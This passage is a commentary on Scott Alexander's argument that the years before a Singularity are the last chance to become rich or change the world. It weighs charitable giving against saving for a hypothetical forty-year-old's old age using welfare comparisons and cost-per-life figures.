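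Alexander argues that if these are the last years in which anyone can become rich, they are also the last in which anyone can change the world, because people who can change the world can usually find someone to pay them for it. Future historians may study this generation closely. According to legend, St Veronica gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to his crucifixion. A million paintings and several churches commemorate her, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. Alexander therefore tells his readers to make art, join the debate or donate to a cause they believe in.

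This is a good answer to someone who already has enough and wants to be richer than the neighbours. It is weaker for the forty-year-old, who earns $60,000 and whose 22% chance of missing out on the riches is not small. One man's promise to give away a tenth of his fortune gives her little security in old age. Hoping for fame is also an odd way to choose where to give, because it leads people towards what historians will notice rather than what will help most.

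Ordinary arguments for giving support Alexander's conclusion better. If equal percentage rises in income add equal welfare, $1,000 does about forty times as much for a Kenyan family living on $1,000 a year as it would if she spent it herself. The gap is smaller if she saves the money. Suppose it would triple by the time she is 65, and she has a 41% chance of reaching that age with only $5,000 to live on for the year. The family would still gain more than three times as much welfare from the $1,000 as she could expect to. She is entitled to care more about her own old age than about strangers, but her belief in the Singularity doesn't reduce their need.

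Deciding how much to give can torment people who take such comparisons seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *The One Comment All The Real Effective Altruists Had About “The Altruists”*, Alexander discusses a television drama in which a character claims that a dollar saves a life. He points out that donors would have used up such cheap opportunities long ago, and that saving a life actually costs about $5,000. He adds that the price of a fancy holiday is still enough to save a child. His own solution is to give away 10% of his income and otherwise not worry about it. For the forty-year-old, that would be $6,000 a year. If she gave that much for twenty years and the cost stayed at $5,000, she would save about 24 children. If each had a 30% chance of a very long life, about seven of them would get one.
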